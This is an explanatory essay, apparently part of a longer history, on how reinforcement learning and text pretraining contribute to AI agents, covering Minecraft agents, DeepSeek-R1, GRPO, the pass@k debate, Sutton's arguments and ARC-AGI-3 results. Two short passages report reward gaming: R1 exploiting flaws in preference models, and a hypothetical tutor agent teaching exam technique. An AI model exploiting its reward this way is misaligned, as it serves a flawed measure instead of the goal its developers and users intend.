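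| System | Information it receives | What it controls | Human knowledge it starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Screen pixels | Mouse and keyboard, 20 times a second | 70,000 hours of video | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| DreamerV3 | Mainly screen pixels | Simplified commands | None | Diamonds |
| Voyager | Text about its inventory and surroundings | Programs that call ready-made functions | GPT-4's training | Diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |

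Wang and colleagues were right not to compare Voyager with agents that use pixels and low-level controls, because Voyager's ready-made functions handled the detailed movements that VPT had to learn. Its success is therefore evidence about planning and knowledge of the game, which players have described at length online. It also bears on claim (c), about pursuing goals over many steps, because GPT-4 kept choosing new tasks and changed its approach when an attempt failed. However, it did this inside a program that controlled when it planned, acted and checked.

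The gap between these methods has since narrowed. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task from a fixed set of recorded play. Like VPT, it used the screen, mouse and keyboard, but it did not need to practise in the game.

### What pretraining and practice each contribute

The Minecraft systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered. Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, changing only a network's starting weights. The network learned to do chores in a simulated home, such as putting two apples in the fridge, by imitating 20,000 demonstrations. On tasks similar to the demonstrations, a network that started from random weights succeeded 91% of the time and one that started from GPT-2's weights 88%. But on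 new combinations, such as putting a plate in the fridge when the training tasks had involved plates and fridges only separately, the network with GPT-2's weights succeeded 58% of the time and the randomly started one 47%.

To test whether the network benefited from what GPT-2 already knew about objects such as plates and fridges, the researchers replaced each word in the input with an unrelated one, so that an instruction to put a fork on the table became nonsense. With all 20,000 demonstrations, the network with GPT-2's weights did just as well on the nonsense as on real instructions. It seems to have gained a general ability to combine items in a sequence, which fits the idea that varied text teaches general-purpose skills. Real words helped only with fewer demonstrations. With 500, the network succeeded 22% of the time with real words and 19% with substituted ones.

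Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied what practice adds to a model that has already learned from text. They placed Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model, in a simulated room. The model read a description of what was in front of it and chose among six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", based on the probability it assigned to each command's words. Its goals included fetching an object and finding the right key for a door, and it earned a reward only when it succeeded.

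After 250,000 steps of RL, Flan-T5 reached its goal 80% of the time. A version that kept only Flan-T5's representations of individual words was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Hermann and colleagues' agent had learned nothing from reward alone, though it also had to interpret pixels. Pretraining let Flan-T5 learn from sparse rewards, as it had for VPT.

On the simpler task of walking to an object, RL also worked better than imitation. The model succeeded 82% of the time after RL, but only 73% after being trained to imitate the same number of steps by a program that always succeeded. One likely reason is that a model that only imitates perfect play never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. This supports the view that interacting with an environment teaches a language model something useful, but not that the interaction has to come first.

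Carta and colleagues call the result functional grounding, meaning that the model's words match how the environment works well enough for it to solve problems there. This grounding was rather narrow. The model performed well with objects that were not in its training, and its success rate fell by only 13% when the objects had invented names such as "faze dax". But the rate fell by 87% when the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". With everything in French, the model was worse at finding an object than an agent that acted at random, although Flan-T5 could translate simple sentences before the training began. Because of the computation required, the experiment used only one environment and a fairly small model, so it does not show whether practice in many environments would give a larger model skills that carry over better.

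## 2024–2026: reinforcement learning applied to pretrained models

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (RL) on GPT-4 mainly to make its answers more useful to people. In 2024 developers returned to an older use of RL and trained models to get better at hard problems by trial and error. The models improved so much at mathematics and programming that it was reasonable to ask whether RL had been necessary after all.

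### How RLVR works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a model of people's preferences. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an algorithm for this called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Each training step works as follows:

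1. The current model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the same question:

   A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive A more likely and those of answers with a negative A less likely. Two safeguards limit how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from an earlier version of itself.

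Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that question.

PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and InstructGPT, usually needs a second large network to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer with other answers to the same question. It doesn't identify which steps made an answer correct, so it also reinforces any unnecessary ones. But over thousands of questions, useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

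### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024. It had learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The table compares both with ordinary chat models from the same companies. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for a model to fix. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

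| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 759 | 2061 | 1134 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 87.2 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 49.2 |

The improvement was largest in competition mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. Scores on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, rose by only a few points.

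The chat models had been through further training of their own, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek's experiment with a model called R1-Zero comes much closer. The company took the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and applied RL directly, without first showing it any demonstrations of good reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The figure in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) is 71.0%, from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.)

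R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. In one answer, the model stopped halfway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it had had an "aha moment", and went back to the beginning, which GPT-4 had rarely done after a bad start.

Revisiting earlier steps within an answer seems to help in a way that repeated attempts don't. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

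R1-Zero performed much worse outside the subjects covered by its reinforcement learning. It mixed English and Chinese within answers, and it scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, compared with 87.6% for R1. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of demonstrations, then about 800,000 further training examples, and rewards from models of people's preferences. It used the preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps R1 learned to exploit flaws in the preference models. So RLVR produced the new skill in mathematics, but DeepSeek still needed imitation and human preferences to make a good general assistant.

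### Why it works now and did not in 2016

A base model already succeeds sometimes. If it solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³² ≈ 48%

Almost half of such problems therefore produce at least one correct answer to reward. At a success rate of 10%, 97% do. By contrast, an agent clicking at random through the eight-click browser task has about one chance in 800 million of succeeding in 32 attempts. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of writing one particular ten-token answer in a single attempt.

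A model can also average 2% by always solving one question in fifty and never solving the others, but then no amount of sampling will give it anything to learn from. Like the XLand agents, it needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides RL into three parts: the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. In his history of the field, researchers had worked mostly on the algorithm. OpenAI then improved the environments with Gym and Universe, but its agents still could not learn to use a computer or carry their skills from one game to another. According to Yao, they lacked prior knowledge, and it came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with RL.

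Yao also thinks that language lets agents apply this knowledge by reasoning before they act. His slides, *Language Agents*, contrast this with earlier agents that learned by trial and error over millions of training iterations and generalised poorly. Someone who has never seen an airline's website can still work out that they must enter a date to see prices. A model that has learned from text can do the same, and so avoid most of the useless clicks.

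DeepSeek's failures are good evidence for this account. The company first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, so RL needed a capable enough model to start from.

DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions, so size was not the only thing that mattered. The experiment also answered the worry that R1-Zero might have picked up some of its reasoning style from OpenAI's models, whose answers appeared on many web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training text. Qwen2-Math could not have learned from o1's answers because it came out in August 2024, before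 o1.

Yao's history leaves out the enormous growth in computing power since 2016. But Carta and colleagues' experiment in a simulated room showed a large benefit from pretraining even without extra computation.

### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

If RL can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes, it may not teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

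pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 64 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@32 is about 75%.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with up to 32 billion parameters to the same models after RLVR. With one attempt per problem, the RL versions did better, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points. But the base models caught up as the number of attempts increased, and overtook the RL versions when it reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The results were similar for programming and for questions about images.

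For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After RL, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| pass@128 | 92% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the model no longer finds a solution that it used to find occasionally.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of RL-trained models was already present in their base models. They found that distillation, in which a model learns to predict the answers of a stronger one, could add new reasoning. If they are right, base models had learned to solve many competition problems from text alone, and RL only made them do it reliably.

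Later studies found the same pattern in other models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model given a short RL run correctly answered 29 school maths problems that it had previously got wrong. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

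*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL models with their starting models, which could all already write long chains of thought. Much of the improvement came from finishing answers within the token limit. On problems where RL had helped most under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the RL models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. When length was not a problem, the RL models were right more often, but they rarely solved problems that the starting models had failed in all eight attempts. Solving those problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the RL models' scores.

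### Objections to the pass@k argument

One objection is that a model can get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

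Luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue's result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest school maths problems it had solved and found correct reasoning for 24 out of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

A second objection is that the way the models were trained may cause the narrowing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through an RL run. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others became unsolvable, so the improvement did not show in the total. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on problems the model usually solved could lower pass@256. This suggests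 that developers can avoid much of the narrowing by choosing harder problems.

Longer training may also help. "What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?" reports that sustained RL produced a modest real gain in reasoning, in addition to a much larger effect from learning to format answers. Yang cites a 2025 study in which prolonged RL increased the number of problems a model could solve. But in Yang's own comparison, ProRL v2, a model trained this way, improved on physics at its usual length limit only because it finished more of its answers within that limit.

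In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied the question in chess, where they could control everything a model had learned. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. For the larger models, RL hardly changed pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts.

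"Almost never" shows how much the dispute depends on the choice of k. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very bad model would eventually write a correct proof, but nobody would say it could prove theorems. If RL raises the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in two, most people would call that a new ability, although pass@k with a large enough k would show no difference. Yue and colleagues' results matter because the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice. Even then, a user without an automatic check would have to find the correct answer among the wrong ones.

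### Agents that search for information

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more if a model interacted with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions required two searches in sequence, so repeated attempts with a single search would not be enough. For example, to find out where the founder of a certain orchestra was born, an agent must first find the founder's name.

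The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at 100 such questions. The original model solved 77 at least once, and a version trained with RL solved 81. A version trained to imitate correct searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73. Unlike in Yue's experiments, the RL model's lead grew with the number of attempts.

The RL model gained five questions over the original and lost one, a difference too small to be conclusive. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model never did, and the reverse happened only once. RL improved the agent's use of the information it found more than its choice of searches.

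*KARL* (2026) describes a larger search agent with a clearer gain. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in sixteen. The agent also solved some training questions that the starting model had failed sixteen times. Sixteen attempts are few compared with the hundreds in Yue's tests, so the starting model might have caught up if given more. But these results suggest that RL adds more when an agent must act, observe the result and decide what to do next.

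### RL during pretraining

Developers normally apply RL after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how early RL could start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and trained each copy further in several ways.

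RL raised the model's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% when applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by RL, even though it gave the model no worked solutions. RL also left the model's scores on other subjects almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

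RL also raised pass@32, so the model could solve more problems within 32 attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues had described appeared only when RL came after fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those solutions, while a model that hadn't seen them had to find its own.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. Those base models may have already learned from many worked solutions during pretraining, which would have had a similar effect to fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues also allowed more attempts, and the base models sometimes overtook the RL versions only after 32 attempts.

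Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens also failed to improve at all, depending on their random starting conditions, and the reported scores exclude them. RL was less effective on the harder problems of MATH. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the benefit of RL much more than making the model four times as large did. This agrees with DeepSeek's success on the small Qwen model and suggests that RL depends heavily on what a model has learned from text.

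Four billion tokens is tiny by current standards, since DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion. But it is still roughly three billion words, about three times what Sutskever thought a person might hear in a lifetime, and a fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality mathematics. So RL can begin much earlier than developers usually begin it, but the experiment is not evidence that RL could replace pretraining.

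### How much training now consists of RL

For R1, RL added little to the computing time already used for pretraining. DeepSeek had reported using about 2.7 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Training R1-Zero with RL took about 101,000 hours on the same type of chip, less than 4% as long. The whole project, including R1, took 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

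The share has grown since then, at least at some companies. In July 2025, xAI said it had run RL for Grok 4 at "pretraining scale". That December, DeepSeek reported that further training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Few developers publish such figures, and the published ones aren't always comparable. An hour of RL also usually involves less arithmetic than an hour of pretraining, because the chips spend much of that hour generating answers one token at a time.

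Research on how best to divide computation between pretraining and RL is at an early stage. In Shen's chess experiments, a weak model gained more from further pretraining than from an earlier start on RL. As total computation grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but it calculates that the best share for RL rises at first and then falls. Neither result shows how to divide computation for a leading model, though both favour a long period of pretraining before RL.

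### Software and computer-use agents

By 2026, leading models could work on a computer for hours, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. RL probably contributed more to this than to GPT-4's exam results. One reason is that reliability matters much more in a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore seem to have given the model a completely new ability.

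DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering when training R1 because the tests took too long to run and slowed training. R1 doubled DeepSeek-V3's score on AIME but improved on SWE-bench Verified only from 42.0% to 49.2%. It also could not use tools such as search engines. Learning to reason about mathematics was evidently not enough to make R1 a good software agent.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes "an entire supply chain of companies" that make RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. This is close to what OpenAI attempted with Universe, except that the agents now start from a language model.

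It is hard to measure how much these environments contribute. At a 2025 conference, the researcher Will Brown said he suspected that Anthropic's Claude was good at working with coding tools because of RL on very similar tasks (AI Engineer, 2025), but Anthropic had not described the environments it used. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new model improved more on agent tasks than on reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 90.9%, compared with only slightly less, 89.9%, for its predecessor. One would expect this pattern from more practice in environments, but better data or more demonstrations could also have produced it.

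No leading model is known to have skipped text pretraining. Shen and colleagues write that RL for language models is "invariably initialized from a pretrained prior", because a model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose name recalls it, was trained without demonstrations of reasoning but still started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek says included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this text taught the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could then pick out the good ones.

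## 2025–2026: the case that AI must still learn from its own experience

According to DeepSeek, text gives a model a useful starting point for reinforcement learning (RL) to build on. Sutton thinks text is the wrong place to start. He accepts that neural networks turned out to be surprisingly good at language, so GPT-4's exam results don't refute him. His objection mainly concerns claim (c), about pursuing goals over many steps, which is the older view that GPT-4 weakened least.

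### Sutton's argument

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Predicting tokens is not a goal, because it changes nothing in the world.
2. Without a goal, no action is better than any other. An RL agent can check whether an action brought reward, but a language model in a conversation never finds out whether it said the right thing.
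3. A language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. If something unexpected happens while it is in use, it doesn't adjust.
4. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, which experience can confirm or correct. A language model has no standard of truth for its actions, so what it learns from text can't serve as prior knowledge for later learning.

People can reject the definition of intelligence without disputing any fact, because it is a choice about how to use the word. The point about feedback is true of pretraining, but developers later supply a standard for judging answers, through people's preferences or automatic checks. Sutton accepts this for mathematics but not for the physical world.

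Patel and Sutton disagreed on a factual question, whether models predict what will happen. Patel pointed out that a model can describe how a user is likely to respond. Sutton replied that this is not a real prediction, because the model won't be surprised or change if the user does something else. He also described the next token as what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. That description fits a finished chatbot better than pretraining, in which a model learns to predict both speakers in a transcript and the error message that follows a programmer's command.

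Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, which RL can then reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned this way. Sutton's conclusion about prior knowledge is therefore the weakest part of his argument. Someone who reads about knots for pleasure has no goal that makes one knot better than another, but still has a head start when they later need to moor a boat.

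### Does starting from text hold a learner back?

Sutton also argues from history. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he wrote that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods such as search and learning overtake it as computers get faster. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add the scalable methods later, but that this had always turned out badly because people become attached to the first approach. Patel answered that supporters of language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and want a language model only as the base. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel treated imitation as continuous with RL and took up Sutskever's comparison of training data to fossil fuel.

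In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that pretraining on text does harm. They asked six models to write very simple programs in two obscure languages, BF and Befunge. BF has only eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. A Befunge program is a grid of symbols that the computer can run through in any direction. The prompts explained all the rules and included examples. The table shows results for three of the models, with ten examples in the prompt for the printing tasks.

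| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF: print a two-letter word | 10% | 13% | 65% |
| BF: copy five characters | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BF: sort five items | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorials | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These models can easily do the same tasks in Python, so much of their programming skill evidently depended on familiar languages. But o1, which did far better than the others in BF, learned from text first and then through RL, so its success is a reason to add RL to pretraining rather than replace pretraining. Sorting a list with BF's eight commands is also hard for people, and all six models date from 2024.

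A second experiment used Go on a small 9×9 board. One program learned by RL alone. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then learned by RL with a penalty for moving away from what they had imitated, much like the penalty in RLHF. The program that learned by RL alone won 92% of its games against the version with a strict penalty, but only 66% against the one with a milder penalty. Han and colleagues expect that with no penalty and unlimited training, both methods would reach the same standard. The penalty therefore seems to have caused much of the imitating programs' disadvantage. The researchers say developers can't simply drop it for language models, because without it the models would start producing gibberish that happens to score well.

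The researchers also trained a small pretrained model, Qwen 1.5B, to identify perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its score on new questions from 89% to 93%. When they first trained it on questions with bare answers, it reached 100% on those questions but only 80% on new ones, even after RL, because it had learned to answer without working through the steps. This is a good argument against training on bare answers, but it provides little evidence about pretraining, since every version had been pretrained.

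Han and colleagues propose to begin with RL instead. They accept that this is infeasible in ordinary language, where a network would have to find rewards by choosing at random among some 40,000 tokens. The network would start with artificial tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games, and move on to harder ones. Developers would then keep its middle layers and adapt the outer ones to language, while a separate memory stored facts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a lot of computation and that the skills might not transfer, which was the problem with DeepMind's XLand agents. Nobody has shown that the proposal works for language, so the claim of "requires" in the paper's title is a conjecture.

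### Children, squirrels and evolution

Sutton's other evidence comes from animals. He told Patel that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone to copy. He gave a clearer example in 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A child learning to say "Paris" hears the sound, but nobody shows the child which muscles to move. Javed, his former student, added that the same movements in somebody else's mouth would produce a different sound.

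This is a strong argument about bodies, and it also suggests why text is a special case. A language model's output and training data both consist of tokens, so the data can show the model exactly what to produce, while no recording could show a child exactly how to move their tongue.

Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain what humans can do that squirrels can't, such as reaching the moon. The two agreed on many of the facts, but a commenter on *On Dwarkesh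 Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought they had talked past each other, since Patel used "intelligence" to mean science and engineering and Sutton used it to mean what infants do.

Karpathy disputes the claim that animals start from nothing. He told Patel in October 2025 that a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, an ability that it can't have learned through RL and that evolution must have built in. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, so developers train models to imitate internet documents, and Karpathy calls the result "crappy evolution". In an essay that MarketNews reposted, he describes pretraining as one possible solution to the "cold start problem", to be followed by RL.

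Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. He argued that evolution must therefore mainly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this but thinks pretraining does both, because models also learn procedures such as in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core", since models rely on memorized knowledge and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. Han and colleagues want something similar, but Karpathy would get it from text.

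### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, who had defended RL in "Reward is enough" (2021), conceded more to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that agents trained in simulations never managed the step to open-ended problems, and that human data produced much more general systems. But they think that in the shift to human data, the field lost the ability of agents like AlphaZero to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect imitation alone to reproduce many human abilities competently, but probably not to surpass people in important subjects.

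Their proposed agent would learn continuously over months or years. If it were helping someone learn Spanish, for example, it would adapt to that person's progress instead of starting afresh in each conversation. Its rewards would come from the results of its actions rather than from an expert's prior judgment of them. Someone who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what already looks good to them, so they could miss a strange recipe that works until someone eats the cake and reports back.

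A neural network would choose which measurements to reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture based on the user's satisfaction. This would let people steer the agent, but a measurement can still be a poor guide to the goal. For example, an agent rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results might mostly teach exam technique.

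Silver and Sutton also argue that a model trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each theory by testing it. Like Perona's argument about causes, this shows that somebody has to do experiments, but not that the model must do them itself.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, as Patel's reply would suggest, then generated 100 million more through RL with a proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). So far there is little sign that starting with imitation limits what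 an AI can later achieve, though imitation alone may.

Silver later left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Learning from experience* (2026).

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't fully model each other, so every agent has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on the part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee learns what a particular client likes and how a particular office works, and no developer could have put all of that into the training data.

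Sutton therefore calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, and says engineers would have to understand the problem before they could generate the right data. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replies that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answers that their engineers have to keep correcting the simulator when it doesn't match the road. He would rather have the agent learn a simulator from its own experience and correct it.

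Sutton said that no one in the field had yet built a system that learns a model of the world and plans with it, though he allowed that a counterexample might exist. DreamerV3, which learns a world model of Minecraft, comes close to being one. Javed made the narrower claim that no system learns such a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered itself, like the private vocabulary athletes develop for their movements.

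In the same conversation, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and put the skilled use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". This is a rough estimate that depends on what else one counts as intelligence, so someone interested in proving theorems would put it higher than someone interested in animal behavior.

His position also softened. In 2025 he told Patel that learning without a goal was "starting in the wrong place", but in 2026 he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. This makes their case much stronger, because they no longer have to show that text is a bad place to start.

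### LeCun's world models

LeCun wants to replace text generation at the centre of AI for a different reason. According to *The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026), he said in January 2025 that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" because they can't model causes. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), can learn from video. One network turns each part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it, and another predicts the summary of a missing or later part. Because JEPA doesn't have to predict pixels, it can represent that a car is about to turn and ignore how the leaves behind it move. In LeCun's design, a system would plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the action that best meets its objective.

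Sutton's ideal agent also learns its model of the world from everything it senses, and he calls reward a small but crucial part of that model. He and LeCun therefore both expect most learning to come from prediction, as in LeCun's cake analogy, but Sutton's agent has to act, while LeCun's system could learn a lot by watching. Niimi notes that Hassabis also said in December 2025 that general AI would need world models that understand physical reality. It is hard to test how much a separate world model would add to a leading language model, because the language model may already contain an implicit one.

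### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a more direct test of Sutton's claim that language models don't adjust to what happens. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize (2026) says this requires learning on the fly, exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals. People could solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1% at launch.

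Part of the difficulty was memory. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see the game but had no record of why it had made its last move. OpenAI tripled the score by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

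ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

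The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists high scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (97.7%).

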